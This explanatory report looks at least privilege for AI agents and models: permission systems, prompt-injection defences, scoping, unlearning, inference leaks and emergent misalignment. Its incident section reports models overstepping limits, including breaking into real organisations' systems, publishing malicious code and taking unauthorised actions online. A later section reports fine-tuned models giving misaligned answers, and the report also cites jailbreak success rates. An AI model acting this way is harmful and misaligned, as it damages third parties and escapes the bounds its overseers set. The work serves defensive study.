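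*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for depending on policies that are easy to get wrong, and warns that hostile tool results may cause an update to loosen them. The solver requests approval for any such loosening, so the danger remains if the approver is a tired person or a setting that approves every request. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent also does not address two kinds of attack. An attacker might mislead the user through the agent's written answer, without causing a forbidden tool call, or stay within the permissions the task needs, for instance by persuading a shopping agent to prefer one of several valid products.

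Rules that restrict a tool's arguments work best when the arguments are simple, such as the recipient and amount of a transfer. They work less well for a coding agent's command line, which accepts text that can start almost any program, because matching that text against a pattern gives little information about what the program will do.

### Other ways to hold an agent to its task

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is designed to keep untrusted text from steering the agent. According to Shi and colleagues, it works out from the user's trusted request which steps to take and how data should pass between them, so text the agent reads later cannot change the course of the program. They add that this requires rebuilding the agent and makes it somewhat less useful. The to-do list is a task where it could be less useful, because the agent can learn the steps only from an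 email.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) returns to capability tokens. It puts the agent in a protection domain, an isolated compartment that the seL4 kernel maintains, and connects the compartment to the outside only through channels for particular functions. An agent whose task is to check a bank balance has no channel to the function that makes payments. Injected text may cause the model to attempt a payment, but the agent has no channel for sending the request. This barrier is stricter than Progent's in one respect, because when Progent runs as a relay outside the agent, it does not intercept calls to tools built into the agent.

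The experiment compares agents confined in this way with agents that can call every tool, using AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks. The agents run on GPT-4o mini, a small model, and repeat each case three times. The tools, attacks and scoring stay unchanged outside the compartment, so that any difference in results comes from the confinement.

Two features of the design limit what it can establish. First, it grants access to whole functions, so an agent allowed to pay a plumber's bill can also pay a stranger unless the payment function itself checks the recipient. Shi and colleagues found this weakness in an older defence that has a model choose the tools for a task and removes the rest. It let through more attacks than Progent and blocked more legitimate work, because each tool was either fully available or absent. Second, the experimenters granted the functions that AgentDojo's own reference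 solution uses for each task. They describe this as what a careful author would grant, but an author working outside a benchmark has no reference solution to copy.

Other designs from 2026 try to work out which permissions an agent needs while it is working. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes AgenTRIM, which checks tool descriptions beforehand and then filters the available tools at each step, and PAuth, which derives a task's limits from parts of the user's request. The paper notes that these parts can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. It also notes that the field has no agreed way to score these systems. A system that blocks everything also blocks attacks, so a fair score would count wrongful refusals, delays and the number of times the user has to step in.

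An agent sometimes needs a powerful tool for a few of its jobs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies agents that choose such a tool when a weaker one would do. One remedy is to instruct the agent to prefer the least privileged tool, avoid elevated permissions and retry at the same level before moving up. Another is to train the model further to tolerate temporary failures and escalate only as a last resort. Both change which tools the agent tends to choose, but the powerful tool remains available. They can therefore complement a check outside the model, but they don't guarantee protection against an attacker who gets the agent to choose the powerful tool.

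### Official guidance and common practice

In May 2026, six national cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It lists privilege risks first, ahead of faulty configuration and bad behaviour by the agent. In its summary, the Directorate asks organisations to introduce agents in stages and limit them to low-risk tasks, with strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring and human oversight. The agencies also advise against giving an agent broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. For repetitive work, they suggest considering whether another solution would carry less risk than an agent,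 or whether the work needs doing at all.

Unlike the cyber agencies, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far asked questions rather than given advice. In a February 2026 draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how an organisation can apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully foresee what it will need to do. They also asked what should happen when a user may see several pieces of information separately, but perhaps should not see the answer an agent produces by combining them. Access lists for individual files cannot settle that question. The draft considers existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. It covers agents that a company runs itself and leaves the harder case of unknown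 agents from outside for later. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said their organisations now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat, which is almost exactly the 1975 argument. Yet when they named their two main controls, only about a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Instructions and constraints built into the AI itself ranked near the top. According to Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, this is because organisations find it hard to say what a new agent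 should be allowed to do and don't want to break the workflow that made it useful, so they plan to restrict it later and rarely do.

### When the holder is very able

Four incidents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show what can happen when a limit exists only in the instructions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that each model was working on a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had left the connection open, and the models got into real organisations' systems. As is normal for such tests, they were running without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its released models.

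Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the two shared a name and the company's systems could be reached from the exercise network. Being able to reach those systems would be a fairly good reason for the assumption in a system built on capability tokens, where a program that can reach an object has been given the right to use it. On an ordinary network, however, a connection may be open by mistake.

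Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and the evidence seems to support this. The models' trained inclinations were a much weaker barrier. In a later simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time, which is a real improvement but still too high a failure rate for a security barrier.

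The investigation also showed that an audit can miss incidents when the auditor doesn't know who holds a permission. Saltzer and Schroeder expected least privilege to keep audits short, but that depends on knowing who holds each permission. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of runs that also had access, including one that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

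A separate incident involved no misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Internet access can be a single entry in a list of permissions, yet it lets a capable hacker try to break into millions of systems. A permission this broad becomes riskier as models become more capable.

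In December 2026, AISI tested how well a properly built boundary holds against AI models. The test network, Zero Energy, imitates a company's. Its designers worked through the likely threats, reviewed its security and planted no way in for the models to find (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience. The models' cyber safeguards were switched off. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had planned, so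 a well-defended company might fare better.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed at Zero Energy in every attempt. The stronger models succeeded by finding routes that the network's designers had not intended. A list of permissions would not show those routes, but they are part of the intruder's authority, which depends on how well the intruder can find flaws in everything it can reach.

This doesn't contradict the proofs about seL4, but most company networks run on software that has no such proofs. On those networks, tight permissions mainly reduce the number of places where an agent can look for a flaw. An administrator who approved an agent's permissions with GPT-5.6 Sol in mind would have to reconsider them when switching to GPT-6 Astra, even if the permissions hadn't changed.

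## Deciding the smallest sufficient set of abilities

An administrator must know what a job needs before withholding everything else. This was easy for the plumber's invoice, because paying it takes five steps and each uses a named tool. Most jobs are longer and change along the way, and a model's abilities, unlike its tools, are not named.

### Need-to-know and default-deny

Under need-to-know, people with a clearance may read a secret paper only if their duties require it. The clearance records only how far the state trusts someone after a background check, so a submarine engineer with a top-secret clearance still can't read a top-secret file on aircraft. In Saltzer and Schroeder's civilian version of the rule, a company may limit a warehouse's stock reports to people with a legitimate reason to judge the manager's work, because the reports also show how well the manager is doing. In both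 cases, someone has to understand the duty well enough to say what it requires.

Nobody can consider every pairing of a person with a file, so the system also needs a default for the rest. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying access by default, which they traced to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. In a large system, people will give some objects too little thought, and it is safer to deny access to those objects.

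Their other argument was that mistakes are noticed sooner under default-deny. Suppose an administrator wants only the accounts department to read the payroll file. Under default-deny, the administrator lists the accountants. If the administrator forgets one, that accountant can't run the month's payroll and complains the same day. Under the opposite rule, the administrator lists everyone who must stay out. If the administrator forgets someone, that person can read the payroll but has no reason to try, so the mistake may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

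Some jobs need a powerful privilege for only a few minutes a month, and granting it permanently would leave it open to misuse the rest of the time. Security engineers therefore use temporary elevation. On Unix-like systems, the `sudo` command lets a user run a single command with an administrator's rights. At many companies, an engineer who needs a stronger role in a cloud account requests it, gives a reason and loses the role after a set time. In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder call this kind of rule a "prescript", a condition that someone must meet before getting access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed.

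Elevation postpones part of the decision until the need arises, when people know much more about the job. Ending elevation can be awkward, though. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that cutting off a user mid-task may cause severe disruption, while letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive.

### Too much access and too little

People grant too much access even when they can choose from a fixed list of permissions. Android developers, for example, had to declare which permissions their apps wanted. For *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt, Chin and colleagues built a tool that worked out which permissions an app's code could use, and ran it on 940 apps. About a third of the apps requested permissions they did not need, in most cases only a few. The paper concluded that many developers had tried to follow least privilege but failed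 because the documentation was poor, so they could not identify the smallest sufficient set even for programs they had written themselves.

The excess is far larger in cloud computing, where a single role can carry thousands of permissions. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks* reported that people and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held. Some of the other 99% may still be necessary, since a permission to restore a lost database could go unused for years, but most of them probably aren't.

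Saltzer and Schroeder's point about mistakes helps explain these numbers. When people have too little access, they complain and an administrator grants more, but they have no reason to complain about having too much. A list of permissions therefore tends to grow, even under default-deny, unless somebody regularly looks for grants to remove.

Too little access can also do serious harm without anyone complaining, because people do not ask for information they do not know exists. The 9/11 Commission made this criticism of US intelligence agencies in its 2004 report. The National Security Agency held information that would have helped to identify one of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi, in January 2000. Other agencies could have obtained it by asking, but nobody asked. The commission objected that a need-to-know system assumes someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information, and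 it wanted the agencies to adopt a "need-to-share" culture.

Need-to-know works well when duties are stable, as in a payroll office, but badly when the job is to find a connection nobody has noticed. People increasingly want AI to do that kind of job.

### Listing what a model should keep

Active scoping uses a denylist of abilities to remove from a model, and passive scoping uses an allowlist of abilities to keep. If developers forget to list a dangerous ability under active scoping, the model keeps it, and they may learn of the mistake only after someone has misused it. Forgetting a useful ability under passive scoping is easier to catch, because users soon find that the model cannot do its job.

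Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, compared the two approaches on four small open models meant to become medical assistants. For the denylist version, they trained each model to forget 40,000 harmful questions and answers while also training it on medical instructions. For the allowlist version, they specified only the medical instructions. They had each model generate text, on the theory that this text reflects what the model knows. They then trained the model to predict every next token in that text with equal probability, while training on the medical instructions counteracted this only for medicine. When the finished model's predictions for a request were close to uniform, a separate check returned a fixed refusal instead of gibberish.

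Both versions answered almost none of the plainly worded harmful questions. The researchers then disguised such questions with 20 kinds of jailbreak that had not appeared in training. The table shows the success rate of these attacks on the first of two jailbreak sets.

| Model | Original | Medical training only | Denylist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 52.5 | 48.6 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
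| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 18.1 | 60.3 | 25.5 | 0.1 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights | 14.2 | 39.2 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion weights | 29.2 | 45.9 | 42.1 | 0.3 |

This is good evidence for Casper's argument that passive scoping also protects against failures nobody foresaw. The denylist blocked the attacks its makers had listed but failed against many they hadn't. A more elaborate denylist method, which adds random noise around the harmful examples, let through under 1% of these attacks on the larger Llama model but 45% on the larger OLMo model. The table also shows that training a model for one job does not by itself restrict it to that job. On three of the four models, medical training alone made jailbreaks more likely to succeed.

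The models lost little medical ability. The largest model's average on four sets of multiple-choice medical questions fell from 50.6% to 47.5%, and medical training alone would have lowered it to 48.0%. The smallest Llama model's score fell from 36.7% to 36.1%, but neither score is far above guessing, so that result is weak evidence about whether a strong model would keep its knowledge. The method removes harmless abilities along with harmful ones. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that it suits a system with a clearly defined job better than a general-purpose assistant.

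In this experiment, "medicine" means whatever the model learned from the training file of medical instructions. The allowlisted models did about as well as models with only medical training on 1,000 real patients' questions written in a different style, so the file's boundary was not extremely narrow. But a file of medical instructions may include lethal doses, which doctors need to know to treat an overdose, and an allowlist would keep that dangerous knowledge along with the rest.

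### A default that the model has to learn

A kernel applies one rule to every unlisted request, but a language model has no such rule unless someone adds one from outside. To make the model itself refuse unlisted requests, developers have to train it on examples and hope that it generalizes to other requests.

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) taught models to accept certain tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and to refuse others, such as summarising a news article. They then tested how far the training extended by trying kinds of request from neither group, such as asking for a sandwich recipe. The models kept their abilities throughout, and the methods aimed only to make them refuse.

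The simplest method was a system prompt, a standing instruction to answer only certain kinds of request. In tests on classification and generation tasks, models with this instruction refused 70% of requests from the group they were supposed to refuse and 42% of requests of unfamiliar kinds. In tests on mathematics and programming, the figures were 33% and 28%. Models trained with circuit breakers, a method that scrambles the model's internal processing of unwanted requests, refused every request from the known group in both sets of tests. They also refused 79% of requests of unfamiliar kinds in the first set and 96% in the second.

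Fine-tuning the model to answer "I cannot answer that" worked best when the training examples covered many kinds of unwanted request, while circuit breakers worked better when the examples covered few. Both methods need a sample of what the model should refuse, so a developer writing an allowlist also has to collect part of a denylist. Sasaki and colleagues avoid this by using the model's own text as the sample.

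This weakens the comparison with Saltzer and Schroeder's default-deny. In the payroll example, a forgotten entry led to a refusal because the system refused whenever it had no instruction. A model that has learned to refuse may still answer a request unlike anything in its training, and that mistake is as easy to miss as a name left off a denylist.

A classifier can provide a firmer default. Delcourt and colleagues tried to restrict two small Llama models to questions about science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Prompts were unreliable, and ordinary fine-tuning only modestly reduced the models' accuracy on other subjects. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal state distinguished permitted from forbidden questions more than 90% of the time at the best layers. Software around the model can then refuse everything the classifier does not recognise as permitted. An error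 rate of a few per cent is still high for a security barrier, because an attacker can rephrase a question many times. Yunis and colleagues found that their classifier sometimes refused requests it should have accepted.

### Hernandez's filters

In his MIT thesis, Hernandez tried a form of passive scoping in which developers edit a model's weights or internal signals after training. He argued that researchers had neglected this approach.

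He used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts a model's list of numbers for a token at one layer into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. It can then rebuild the original list from the longer one. The original numbers are hard for people to interpret, but the few nonzero entries in the longer list, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as legal language or the names of proteins.

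A filter for one permitted task can use these features as follows:

1. Run examples of the task through the model and record which features become active.
2. Keep those features and mark all the others for removal.
3. When a new request arrives, rewrite the model's internal numbers as features and set the marked ones to zero.
4. Rebuild the internal numbers from the remaining features and pass them to the next layer.

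A developer can measure what a job needs by checking which of the model's features appear in examples of that job, then filtering out the rest. Similarly, an administrator can read an account's log and remove every permission the account has not used. Both methods miss rare needs. If none of the medical examples mentions snakebite, the filter may remove a feature that the model needs for snakebite. The developer also has to decide how often a feature must appear in the examples to be kept. Raising this threshold blocks more of what the filter should block, but it also damages the permitted task.

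Hernandez compared his filters with prompt engineering and with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights. He found that the filters increased safety relative to both, but conceded that they "leave room for improvements". The gain over fine-tuning is the more interesting result, because prompts did so poorly in the tests by Yunis and colleagues.

Other work raises doubts about sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these could help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied directly to the model's internal numbers, did better and took little compute. The team then gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. This suggests that developers should compare a filter like Hernandez's with a probe that blocks requests outside the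 permitted task. It doesn't refute Hernandez's approach, because detecting a harmful request is a different job from filtering out abilities.

### When a domain is a boundary

Scoping sets a model's limits before anyone uses it. Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should need positive permission to search across all domains, which is closer to temporary elevation than to scoping.

Suppose the operators of a water plant ask such an AI for a cheap pump that will pass next month's inspection. The AI searches within engineering, comparing seals, valves and motors, and finds nothing within the budget. It then asks for permission to search more widely. The operators approve the request, and the wider search produces two plans: lease a pump instead of buying one, or move the inspection to a day when a lenient inspector is on duty. The operators accept the first plan and reject the second before the AI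 acts on either.

This works only if wide searches are rare enough for the operators to review each one carefully. If the AI requests one every few minutes, they will probably start approving them out of habit.

The design also depends on what a domain is. In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, a domain is the set of objects that a user or program can currently access directly, and the system has a record of that set. Yudkowsky's domains are subjects, such as engineering, and no comparable record exists for them. For operators to be able to check that a search stayed within engineering, several things would have to be true of the AI:

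- Something other than the planner assigns knowledge and search steps to domains. Otherwise the planner could file the plan about the lenient inspector under "scheduling".
- Knowledge from other domains cannot influence the search, even through calculations that several domains share.
- The planner has no way to widen a search except through the point where operators give permission.
- The standard by which the AI judges plans also stays within the domain. If the AI ranks pumps by how likely the inspector is to approve them, it will favour pumps that impress the inspector, even though every candidate is a pump.

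The standard for judging plans is easy to overlook, because a list of the options the AI considered would look harmless. It is also hard to get right, because people usually want plans that other people will accept.

A conventional program can meet all of these conditions. A satnav searches only roads because it contains only a map of roads, and it ranks routes by time or distance. A language model's knowledge is not divided this way. According to *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), a network's skills are often spread across its parts and entangled with one another, so removing parts is an imperfect way to narrow the network.

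Developers can try to build in the divisions during training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) studies models with a core and auxiliary parts that developers can switch off, for subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology. To check the boundary, the researchers compare the model with one trained without any data on the subject. They find that switching off a part mainly makes the model worse at predicting words that belong to that part's subject. If a planner were built this way, software outside it could record which parts were on during a search, and operators could approve a specific set of parts. Human psychology, the subject Yudkowsky most wants to keep out of an engineering search, would be much harder to isolate than virology, because nearly all writing about people teaches something about how they behave.

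Another approach leaves the model unchanged and tries to detect the subject from its internal activity. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to record the most active features at each of a series of layers, after dropping features so common that they reveal little about the subject. The resulting pattern helps identify inputs from outside the permitted domain. This might flag a request for legal advice made to a medical assistant. But the request for a pump is a proper engineering request, and the danger lies in where the AI looks for an answer. To detect that, a monitor would have to classify the steps of the search as they happened and recognise a thought about the inspector even within a calculation about pumps.

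### When the job itself is dangerous

Least privilege can remove only the abilities a job does not need. An assistant that answers patients' questions does not need to write malicious software, so developers can try to remove that ability without making the assistant less useful. But a system that tests a company's software for security flaws must be able to find them, so developers cannot remove that ability, even though anyone who gains control of the system can use it to attack the company.

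Even the minimum abilities needed for a pivotal act are probably very advanced, partly because some of the developers whom the first system has to stop would presumably resist. Any plan on that scale seems to require inventing technology beyond anything people have, breaking into well-defended computers, or persuading a great many people very quickly. The minimality principle is to choose the plan that requires the least dangerous abilities, but even those may be enough to cause a catastrophe if the AI's aims are wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule doesn't help here, because it applies only after someone has chosen the job.

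One critical response is to choose a different job for the first AGI. On this view, its specification would leave out any pivotal act and require only that people can meaningfully align it with humanity and that it is otherwise as harmless as possible. It would still be valuable, because its builders could use what they learned to make a stronger one later.

The critics also argue that planning a pivotal act creates dangers. The system might not shut down soon enough after the act. Even if it did, people who had no say in the act would be furious, and the system's builders might switch it back on to protect themselves. They could end up ruling by force because few people accepted their right to rule. Anyone who learned of the plan and disagreed with it would also have a reason to finish a powerful system first, which would speed up the race that was supposed to justify the act.

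In Yudkowsky's scenario, dropping the pivotal act makes the first system safer but does not stop another developer's AI from destroying the world six months later. What the builders learned from their harmless system would help only if, within those six months, they could apply it and persuade every other developer to do the same.

The reply is strong if the deadline is real and only a pivotal act could hold back the other developers. It is much weaker if the other developers are years behind, or if governments could restrain them by law or agreement. The builders would then have time to start with a safer system, and little reason to give the first AGI a job that requires such dangerous abilities.

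## Why learned abilities do not separate like permissions

Even when a job is harmless and the developer knows exactly which abilities it needs, it may be impossible to withhold all other abilities without damaging the needed ones. An administrator can remove a clerk's access to the payroll file without affecting the clerk's access to other files. But a trained model's abilities share data, internal features and skills, so changing one often changes others. This entanglement is the main reason to doubt that a rule for permissions can also work for abilities.

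Learned abilities can be entangled because a withheld fact follows from facts the model keeps, because information that serves one purpose also serves another, or because a dangerous task needs the same skill as a harmless one. Database designers in the 1980s were already struggling to stop users from inferring withheld facts from the ones they could see.

### Secrets that follow from permitted facts

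A multilevel database holds records at several levels of secrecy and shows each user only what their clearance covers. *Views for Multilevel Database Security* (Denning, Akl and colleagues, 1987) uses the example of a database of cargo flights. One table gives the weight of each kind of item, and another gives the number of each item on each flight. Suppose these figures are secret, but the total weight of an item aboard a flight is top secret. A user with only a secret clearance who sees that a flight carries 50 crates of 40 kilograms each can multiply the two numbers to get the top-secret total of 2,000 kilograms.

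Every access check worked. Deleting the total from the database would make no difference, because the user never read it. Anyone who knows two of the three numbers can calculate the third, so Denning and colleagues concluded that it is unsafe to classify two of them lower than the remaining one. To protect the total, the owner must also withhold the unit weight or the quantity, perhaps from a loading crew that needs both. Their design records such relationships in the database so that the system can account for them when classifying data, but they thought it impractical to record every one.

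A refusal can also reveal a secret. In the same database, flights to Iran are top secret. The rule that classifies them must be top secret too, since anyone who read it would know that the hidden flights go to Iran. Suppose a user with only a secret clearance tries to add a flight under a number that a hidden flight already has. An error message would reveal the hidden flight, so the system accepts the new record and keeps both.

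*NCSC Technical Report*, a 1990s survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, calls such deductions the inference problem. In the related aggregation problem, a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. An intelligence agency's telephone book is classified even though each entry is unclassified. A list of every broken circuit in a communications network might show an enemy which remaining link to cut, though a single broken circuit is no secret. Someone has to decide how many items make a collection too sensitive, and the survey notes that it is hard to find anyone who can do this for a list of Army units.

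An inference, unlike a covert channel, needs no accomplice with access to the secret, and it works even if the secret was never in the database. Much of the research assumed people reason only from the database's contents, but Ashby and colleagues pointed out that a real adversary also uses specialist knowledge and common sense. A language model applies a great deal of both to whatever facts it has, and combining facts is one of the main things people want it to do.

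### Facts rebuilt from training data

To keep a model from learning how to make a pathogen, a developer can delete every document that explains it, but descriptions of ordinary laboratory procedures may still contain enough evidence to work it out. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can combine evidence from several documents when no single one gives the answer.

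In their best-known experiment, the researchers gave five cities, including Paris and Lagos, meaningless names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each city, giving its distance and direction from known cities. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single statement came close to identifying the renamed city. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised. They then asked the model which city each name stood for. The prompt contained none of the distances, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. It named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had worked out, for example to pick a typical local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries.

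The model seems to have identified the cities during training rather than when it answered. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed the task.

In another experiment, researchers trained models on individual flips of a biased coin and asked whether it came up heads 70% or 80% of the time. A person would need at least 122 flips to tell these apart with 90% confidence. The models' absolute accuracy was not high, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave that answer a higher probability. The researchers could use these probabilities to correctly classify 22 of 24 fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4. In a third task, models that had seen only the inputs and outputs of simple mathematical functions could often write down the function, and could also work backwards from an output to an input.

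These results are weaker evidence about pathogens than they may appear. GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris, so it only had to connect a new name to the city. A developer who filtered out dangerous biology would also remove the corresponding background knowledge. The training data in these experiments also consisted entirely of clues, whereas clues in ordinary training data are scattered among billions of irrelevant documents. Performance was poor when the hidden fact was a pair of functions with no name attached. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this with anything complex enough to matter for safety.

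However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted, and both are now far behind the best models. Current models can also reason in writing at length, which the experiment did not allow. A model that never worked out a withheld fact during training might still work it out when a user asks, just as a program can use any number it can calculate.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends this line of research to abduction, in which a model looks for the explanation that best fits what it has seen. It discusses earlier findings that models absorb more from a source when other training data supports it than when that data contradicts it. A developer who tried to hide a dangerous fact by adding false documents might therefore fail, because the model could learn from the rest of the training data that those documents are unreliable.

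The owner of the cargo database can see that weight times quantity gives the total, but no developer can list everything that can be inferred from trillions of words of text. The list would also grow each time the model's reasoning improved, even if the text stayed the same.

### A limit on least-privilege learning

The theorems of Stadler and colleagues concern a different kind of leak. In their setting, a person wants to use an online service without handing over a photograph. The person's phone converts the photograph into a list of numbers, called a representation, and sends only that. The service needs to predict one label from the representation, such as whether the person is smiling. Stadler and colleagues count each attribute the service can learn about the photograph as one privilege, so under least privilege the service would learn the label and nothing else.

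Taken literally, this is impossible, because the label itself gives other things away. In the collection of face photographs they studied, people had labelled women "attractive" more often than men, so anyone who learns that label can guess the person's sex a little better. Stadler and colleagues call this the task's fundamental leakage. No representation that serves the task can avoid it, so their definition limits only what the representation reveals beyond it. For every attribute S, it requires that

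Pr[guessing S correctly from the representation and the label] ÷ Pr[guessing S correctly from the label alone] ≤ 2^γ

where the guesser always makes the best possible guess. If γ is 0, the representation reveals nothing that the label does not. If γ is 1, it can make an attribute at most twice as easy to guess.

They measure a representation's utility in a similar way. They divide the accuracy it allows in predicting the label by the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, then take the base-2 logarithm of the result. Their main result, Theorem 2, is that a representation with utility greater than γ cannot satisfy the definition with that γ. In other words, it must leak at least as much about something else as it reveals about the label.

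Suppose half the people in the photographs are labelled as smiling, and the representation lets the service predict the label with 90% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, so the utility is log2(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. By the theorem, some attribute must then be at least 1.8 times easier to guess from the representation than from the label alone.

The theorem assumes that every label is possible for every input. This is realistic for matters of opinion, or when labelers make mistakes. If each photograph determined its label, the phone could work out the label and send only that, which would satisfy the definition with γ at 0. Under the theorem's assumption, a representation can reach 0 only if it carries no information about the photograph.

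A hypothetical example shows where the leak comes from. Half the photographs show a clear smile and half a clear frown, and the people labelling them are wrong 10% of the time. The phone sends only the word "smile" or "frown", which matches the label 90% of the time.

Suppose each photograph also has a number. Among those labelled "smiling", the real smiles share the numbers 1 to 9 equally, and the mislabelled frowns all get 10. The photographs labelled "not smiling" are numbered the same way, with smiles and frowns swapped. Someone who knows only the label has a 10% chance of guessing a photograph's number. Suppose the label is "smiling" and the guesser also knows the word the phone sent. If the word is "smile", the guess succeeds one time in nine, and if the word is "frown", it always succeeds. On average, the guess succeeds 20% of the time, twice as often as with the label alone.

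Nobody would mind if a service could guess this number. The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but not that the attribute matters to anyone. The phone sent only its best guess at the label, which most people would consider a good example of least privilege. A message with only two possible values can at most double the chance of guessing any attribute correctly, so designers can limit leaks by keeping the message short. Experiments are needed to find out whether useful representations leak things people care about.

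Using 13,143 face photographs, Stadler and colleagues trained a small image network to predict one of 12 attributes while an adversary tried to infer another from the network's last layer. For every task, the last layer revealed more about at least one other attribute than about the one the network was trained to predict. A network trained to recognise smiles made it easier to infer whether a person was white, and one trained to recognise oval faces revealed a lot about gender.

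They then retrained each network to hide whichever attribute had leaked most. That leak shrank, but in every case the network still leaked more about another attribute than it had learned about its own task. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect. A list of attributes to hide therefore has the same weakness as a denylist, which blocks only what is on it.

Earlier researchers had hoped that least-privilege learning would preserve more accuracy than local differential privacy, an older safeguard that adds enough randomness that any two people's data produce similar outputs. Stadler and colleagues showed that the same limit on usefulness applies to both.

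Theorem 2 concerns what an observer can learn about one person's private data from a shared representation. A dangerous ability is something the model itself can do, so the theorem does not prove that nobody can build a model with useful abilities and no dangerous ones.

Only an analogy connects the two. A representation of a computer program good enough for repairing the program will probably also contain information useful for attacking it. This is plausible, and the experiments with faces lend it some support. But information in one layer of a network does not give the model an ability unless later layers use it, and the information that leaks could be harmless. The theorem's assumption also fails for the many tasks that have a single, checkable answer, such as whether a program compiles. Showing that dangerous and useful abilities overlap therefore requires evidence from language models.

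### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who in early 2025 fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the answer contained a security hole without mentioning it. None of the examples concerned ethics or AI. Yet on a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. Training on control examples, in which the user asked for insecure code for a security class, did not have the same effect, so the apparent intent behind the code mattered as well as the code.

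Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven, affecting some questions much more than others. They tried different training schedules to find a version of the model that had learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. Fine-tuning also shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways for the training prompts and the unrelated test questions. The model's activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would be affected, so the pattern seems to depend on what the model had already learned.

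Work at Anthropic suggests the same thing. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment, with those of the original models. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that the neurons acquired in pretraining. If a function already operates in many situations, strengthening it for one task will tend to strengthen it in other situations too.

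In an operating system, this would be like giving a program access to one directory and having it delete files in another. But emergent misalignment is a change in what Casper calls tendencies. GPT-4o could write a speech for an AI tyrant before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning made it more likely to write one unasked. The experiment is strong evidence that tendencies spread from one subject to another, but only indirect evidence about skills.

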